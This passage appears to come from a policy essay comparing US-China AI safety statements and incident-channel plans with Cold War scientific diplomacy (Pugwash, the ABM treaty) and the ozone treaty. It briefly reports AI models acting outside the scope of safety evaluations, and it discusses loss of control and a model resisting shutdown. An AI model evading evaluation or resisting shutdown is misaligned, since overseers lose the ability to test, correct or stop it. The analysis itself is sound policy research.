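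Chan says that an American security company used AI to develop an experimental tool that could rapidly compromise accounts on WeChat, the messaging service with 1.4 billion monthly users. The tool was not released, but according to Chan it made the Chinese more concerned about the danger.

The two governments agree much less about who the attackers are. Chen describes threats from hostile forces and points to American models. Bessent described "dangerous" Chinese AI models that people were using in cyberattacks, and argued that America's best defence was to keep its technological lead. The London signatories had avoided this dispute by writing about non-state actors. The belief about what AI can do is widely shared, but each government's policy response to it may make the other feel less safe.

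The evidence of shared concern is weaker for biological misuse. The Singapore contributors treated it as a priority, and in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun listed biological risks among the dangers common to both countries. Chan also thinks neither country wants terrorists to use AI to create viruses. But no official Chinese statement cited here is as specific about biological misuse as Chen's is about cyberattacks, and his six risks do not include biological weapons.

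### Loss of control, near or far

Many people outside IDAIS now accept that AI could escape human control in some sense. Sun's list of common risks includes losing control over AI agents. The incidents of 2026 have also made the subject harder to dismiss as an American preoccupation, because one involved a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists it among the models that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations.

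It is less clear that people mean the same thing by "loss of control." Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term (失控) for AI. In general Chinese usage, it can mean that something no longer follows rules or human wishes, or that people can no longer steer it. A chatbot that keeps giving forbidden answers would fit the first meaning, but only the second is close to what Bengio and his co-authors feared in *Science*.

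Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked research institute, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for risks and on levels of response instead of an abstract red line. This approach would suit the alert channel, which needs a rule for when to send an alert. It would also require officials to decide questions that the Beijing signatories left open, such as how much power-seeking is "undue".

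The greatest differences are over how soon control might be lost and how bad the result would be. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. The Chinese companies Chan describes think runaway self-improvement is a long way off, and Zhou Bo, another researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, told China Daily that AI's possible negative consequences are still unclear. The Beijing signatories wrote only that existential risks may arise "within our lifetimes". Hubinger, Zhou and a Chinese executive could all accept that phrase while disagreeing by decades about the timing.

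The alert channel may eventually provide better evidence of whether the two governments share the Shanghai signatories' fear. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several ideas about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Governments could adopt either rule while seeing AI as a powerful but ordinary source of accidents. It would be much stronger evidence of a shared fear if they also agreed to report a model that resisted shutdown inside a laboratory, before it had harmed anyone.

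## Earlier joint statements by scientists from rival states

The Beijing signatories wrote that scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, but did not specify which coordination they meant. The obvious candidate is Pugwash, a conference series that has brought together scientists from rival states since 1957. Noema presents IDAIS as a similar exchange and credits Pugwash with influencing treaties on nuclear testing, nuclear proliferation and missile defence, as well as the conventions against chemical and biological weapons.

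Historians have read some of the Soviet files on Pugwash, so they can compare what Soviet scientists said publicly with what they told their superiors. Nobody outside China can yet do this for the China-based IDAIS signatories.

### A manifesto without Soviet signatures

Pugwash grew out of a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell released in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. The signatories warned that nuclear war could end the human species and called on scientists from East and West to meet.

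No Soviet scientist signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Fabian Lüscher reconstructed the reasons from Soviet archives in a chapter of *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, eds., 2020). Russell had sent a draft to seventeen people, including one Soviet, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. With the approval of the Communist Party leadership, Skobeltsyn sent a cautiously positive reply, but he wanted a meeting to edit the final text, and Russell published it without one. Skobeltsyn may have agreed with what the manifesto said about nuclear war but lacked permission to sign, so the missing signature is weak evidence of what he believed.

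In October 1956, Russell met Alexander Topchiev, a chemist and senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, to plan the conference. By Topchiev's account, Russell wanted unanimous resolutions and proposed keeping disputed political questions off the agenda. Unanimity reached this way is weaker evidence of broad agreement, because it depends partly on the organisers choosing suitable topics. Russell also asked what Topchiev thought of the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days before. Topchiev answered that he had no Soviet newspapers to hand and that the English ones contradicted each other.

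### Twelve pages of directives

Twenty-two scientists attended the first conference in July 1957, in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Party leadership had approved the four members of the Soviet delegation. Three were scientists, including Topchiev and Skobeltsyn. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially a translator but also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

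A few weeks later the Party ordered a statement supporting the latest Soviet proposal, a halt to nuclear tests without inspections. By 13 August, 198 Soviet scientists had signed. Because the Party had ordered the statement, scientists who doubted the proposal were probably almost as likely to sign as those who believed in it, so the signatures are almost no evidence of what any of them thought. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov said that the government "stands on the same point of view as we do", which he would have said whether or not he believed it.

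The delegates to the second conference, in 1958, carried twelve pages of directives. Much of this was policy, but the directives also required delegates to assume as fact that installations for the peaceful use of atomic energy "do not constitute a danger". Soviet research on low doses of radiation was only just beginning at the time. A joint text that repeated this claim would have been no evidence of what Soviet scientists knew about radiation.

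The public and internal accounts differ most clearly on the sixth conference, held in Moscow in 1960. The official statement described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", but the Soviet delegates' report to the authorities described arguments and American accusations from the start.

As Lüscher points out, the delegates had good reason to exaggerate the quarrels in their internal report, because they had to convince the Party that they had followed its directives and defended its policies. The report is therefore not necessarily more truthful than the public statement. The files show that Soviet scientists described the same meeting differently to different audiences, but not what they privately believed.

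The delegates also took new ideas to their leaders, as well as repeating official positions. At the 1958 conference the American physicist Leo Szilard suggested small, unofficial talks between Soviet and American scientists. Topchiev and two leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme took the idea to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that June, and the Party leadership approved it within weeks. The talks began in Moscow in 1960, after the sixth conference.

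People were supposed to take part in Pugwash as private individuals, a rule that the Nobel Prize website's page *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* calls "basic". Other governments also bent it. In *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a set of reviews of recent research on Pugwash, Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note that the Chinese government controlled its delegation to serve state interests. Some American delegates kept in close contact with the White House, and in the early 1960s the State Department barred certain government advisers from meeting Soviet scientists bilaterally through Pugwash. But Americans could refuse to attend, or criticise Washington afterwards, at much less risk.

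The case of Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, illustrates that risk. He wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982, while the authorities were persecuting him for his political dissent. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the letters as a critique of Soviet science diplomacy and of the limits of the Pugwash dialogue. The second letter never reached the anniversary meeting he wrote it for. Anyone who read only the official delegation's statements would have missed the views of one of the country's best-informed critics.

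### The argument over missile defence

The best case that Pugwash changed beliefs concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Many American strategists thought that ABMs, though defensive, would make war more likely.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their reasoning. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a defence that can stop 100. If the side without the defence fires all its warheads first, 900 get through and the defence is nearly useless. But if the side with the defence attacks first and destroys 90% of its rival's warheads, the rival has only 100 left to retaliate with, and the defence can stop them all. The defence therefore helps its owner most in a surprise attack on the rival.

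If one side has 100 interceptors, its rival needs 200 warheads to survive a first strike to be sure of landing 100 in retaliation. At a survival rate of 10%, that means an arsenal of 2,000, so the rival has a reason to build 1,000 more warheads than it would need without the interceptors. The argument for limiting defences was that both sides would be safer if each knew that the other could always retaliate.

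Soviet participants did not accept this at first. In 1959 Topchiev forwarded one of Szilard's papers on a stable balance of terror to the Party's Central Committee, describing it as an appeal for a "cynical price list of cities" that the two sides could destroy. He recommended against publishing it because Soviet editors would have to attack it, which would damage relations with Szilard. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still publicly justified missile defence as a way to save lives.

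Five years later both governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each of them to two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors each. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the idea behind the treaty to a community of American experts. The US government adopted their theory as the basis for negotiations, and the theory spread to the Soviet Union. Adler also found that this community was itself a coalition of factions, which had only some views in common and opposed the same rivals.

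No two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations depended on what Adler called causal theories and abstract models. In this respect, missile defence resembles loss of control over AI more than it resembles most scientific questions. Experts on both sides could come to share a theory, but they could not confirm it by experiment. Adler also traced the belief to a single country, so Soviet acceptance did not independently confirm it.

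Evangelista's *Unarmed forces* (1999) focuses on how the idea of limiting defences reached Soviet leaders. American scientists worked hard to persuade their Soviet colleagues of it, and the talks that Szilard had proposed gave them a regular opportunity to do so. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet members of this study group included the physicist Lev Artsimovich and its chairman Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy. The American side included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits Artsimovich and Millionshchikov with helping to persuade their government.

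If that is right, what Artsimovich and Millionshchikov did at home is much better evidence of belief than the 198 signatures from 1957. The signatories endorsed a policy the Party already had, while the two men argued for a change. They probably would not have done so unless they thought the American argument was at least partly correct.

Some of the evidence for their influence comes from people with an interest in claiming it. One archival document that Evangelista found particularly valuable is a report from September 1972, four months after the treaty was signed, in which Millionshchikov tried to justify continued government support for Pugwash. He therefore had reason to emphasise his group's part in the treaty.

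Not everyone in Pugwash accepted the theory of deterrence. Its Japanese scientists wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and in the 1960s they objected to discussions that took deterrence for granted.

### Cost and strategic interest

Many observers think such networks had negligible influence, a view Evangelista set out to refute. The rival explanation is that the two governments limited missile defences because the systems were expensive and might not work, and because neither wanted to pay for the larger arsenals that would follow. The Soviet leadership also had reason to fear a technological race with a richer country. A leader could accept all these reasons while completely rejecting the American theory of deterrence.

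Rani tested Evangelista's account in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum. She concluded that the scientists probably made a difference, but only because Soviet leaders were already strongly inclined to agree for other reasons. In a reply to a reader, she wrote that she did not think Pugwash was necessary for the treaty, but guessed that it had made an agreement considerably more likely.

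The treaty is only weak evidence that both governments shared the theory. They would probably have signed if they shared it, but they might well have signed just to save money. Even the American government's belief is in doubt. Another of Rani's readers, a doctoral student working on arms control, pointed to recent scholarship suggesting that many US nuclear policymakers never accepted mutual vulnerability and kept seeking an advantage.

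The two explanations partly overlap, because a judgement about cost depends on technical beliefs. A government that expects missile defence to work may consider it worth almost any price, and it needs scientists to tell it whether the system will work. Most plausibly, money and strategy made Soviet leaders willing to listen, and scientists gave them a respectable reason to drop a policy they had defended in public. If so, the treaty is good evidence that some Soviet scientists had changed their minds, but much weaker evidence that the Party leadership had.

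The Beijing signatories' claim about the Cold War is defensible because they wrote only that coordination "helped". But a Soviet scientist's signature on a joint text was often poor evidence of what he or she believed, so the precedent doesn't support treating a signed statement as what all its signatories believe.

### The ozone layer

The 1992 issue of *International Organization* that Haas introduced also contains an article on the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen to about two thirds of its earlier level.

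British scientists had measured the ozone loss over Antarctica from the ground, using a standard instrument that compares the strength of sunlight at different ultraviolet wavelengths. American satellite data showed the same loss across the continent. A Soviet scientist who suspected a British mistake or an American trick could check readings from Soviet stations. Missile defence differed greatly in this respect, because nobody could measure whether deterrence worked.

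Here too, measurement was only part of the reason governments agreed. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still establishing what caused the Antarctic ozone loss, and its first version only required cuts in CFCs. Flights through the ozone hole that season provided strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase the gases out. The prospect of affordable substitutes also made agreement easier. But governments tightened the treaty as the evidence improved, as one would expect if they had come to believe the science.

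### How IDAIS compares

Some IDAIS claims could come close to the ozone standard. Any competent laboratory, in Shanghai or California, can repeat an experiment on an open model to check whether the model deceives its testers. The London claims about cyberattacks fall short of that standard for now, because the evidence came largely from models that Chinese scientists could not test. The forecast that AI might one day escape human control is more like the theory of deterrence, because experiments can make it more or less plausible but the event has not happened.

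The pressure on signatories seems much lighter than it was in Moscow in 1957. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting, did not sign, and still joined the steering committee in Singapore. Zeng Yi signed the five red lines and later criticised them in print. This suggests that scientists can refuse or dissent without serious consequences, at least on this subject, which makes the signatures of others more informative. It does not prove that nobody received instructions. Western scientists could suspect in 1958 that their Soviet colleagues had orders, but historians gained access to the twelve pages only decades later.

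Several China-based signatories have also made the same claims at home. Topchiev had done so too, calling the fight against the nuclear arms race a "sacred duty" of scientists in *Pravda*, the Party's newspaper, but the Soviet government was already telling its readers the same thing. Yao's warning in Shanghai that people could be "eliminated" is better evidence, because it went well beyond Chinese officials' published remarks about control. The closest equivalent to what Artsimovich and Millionshchikov did would be a memo in which Yao or Xue Lan tried to persuade a ministry to drop an existing policy, but no such memo is publicly known.
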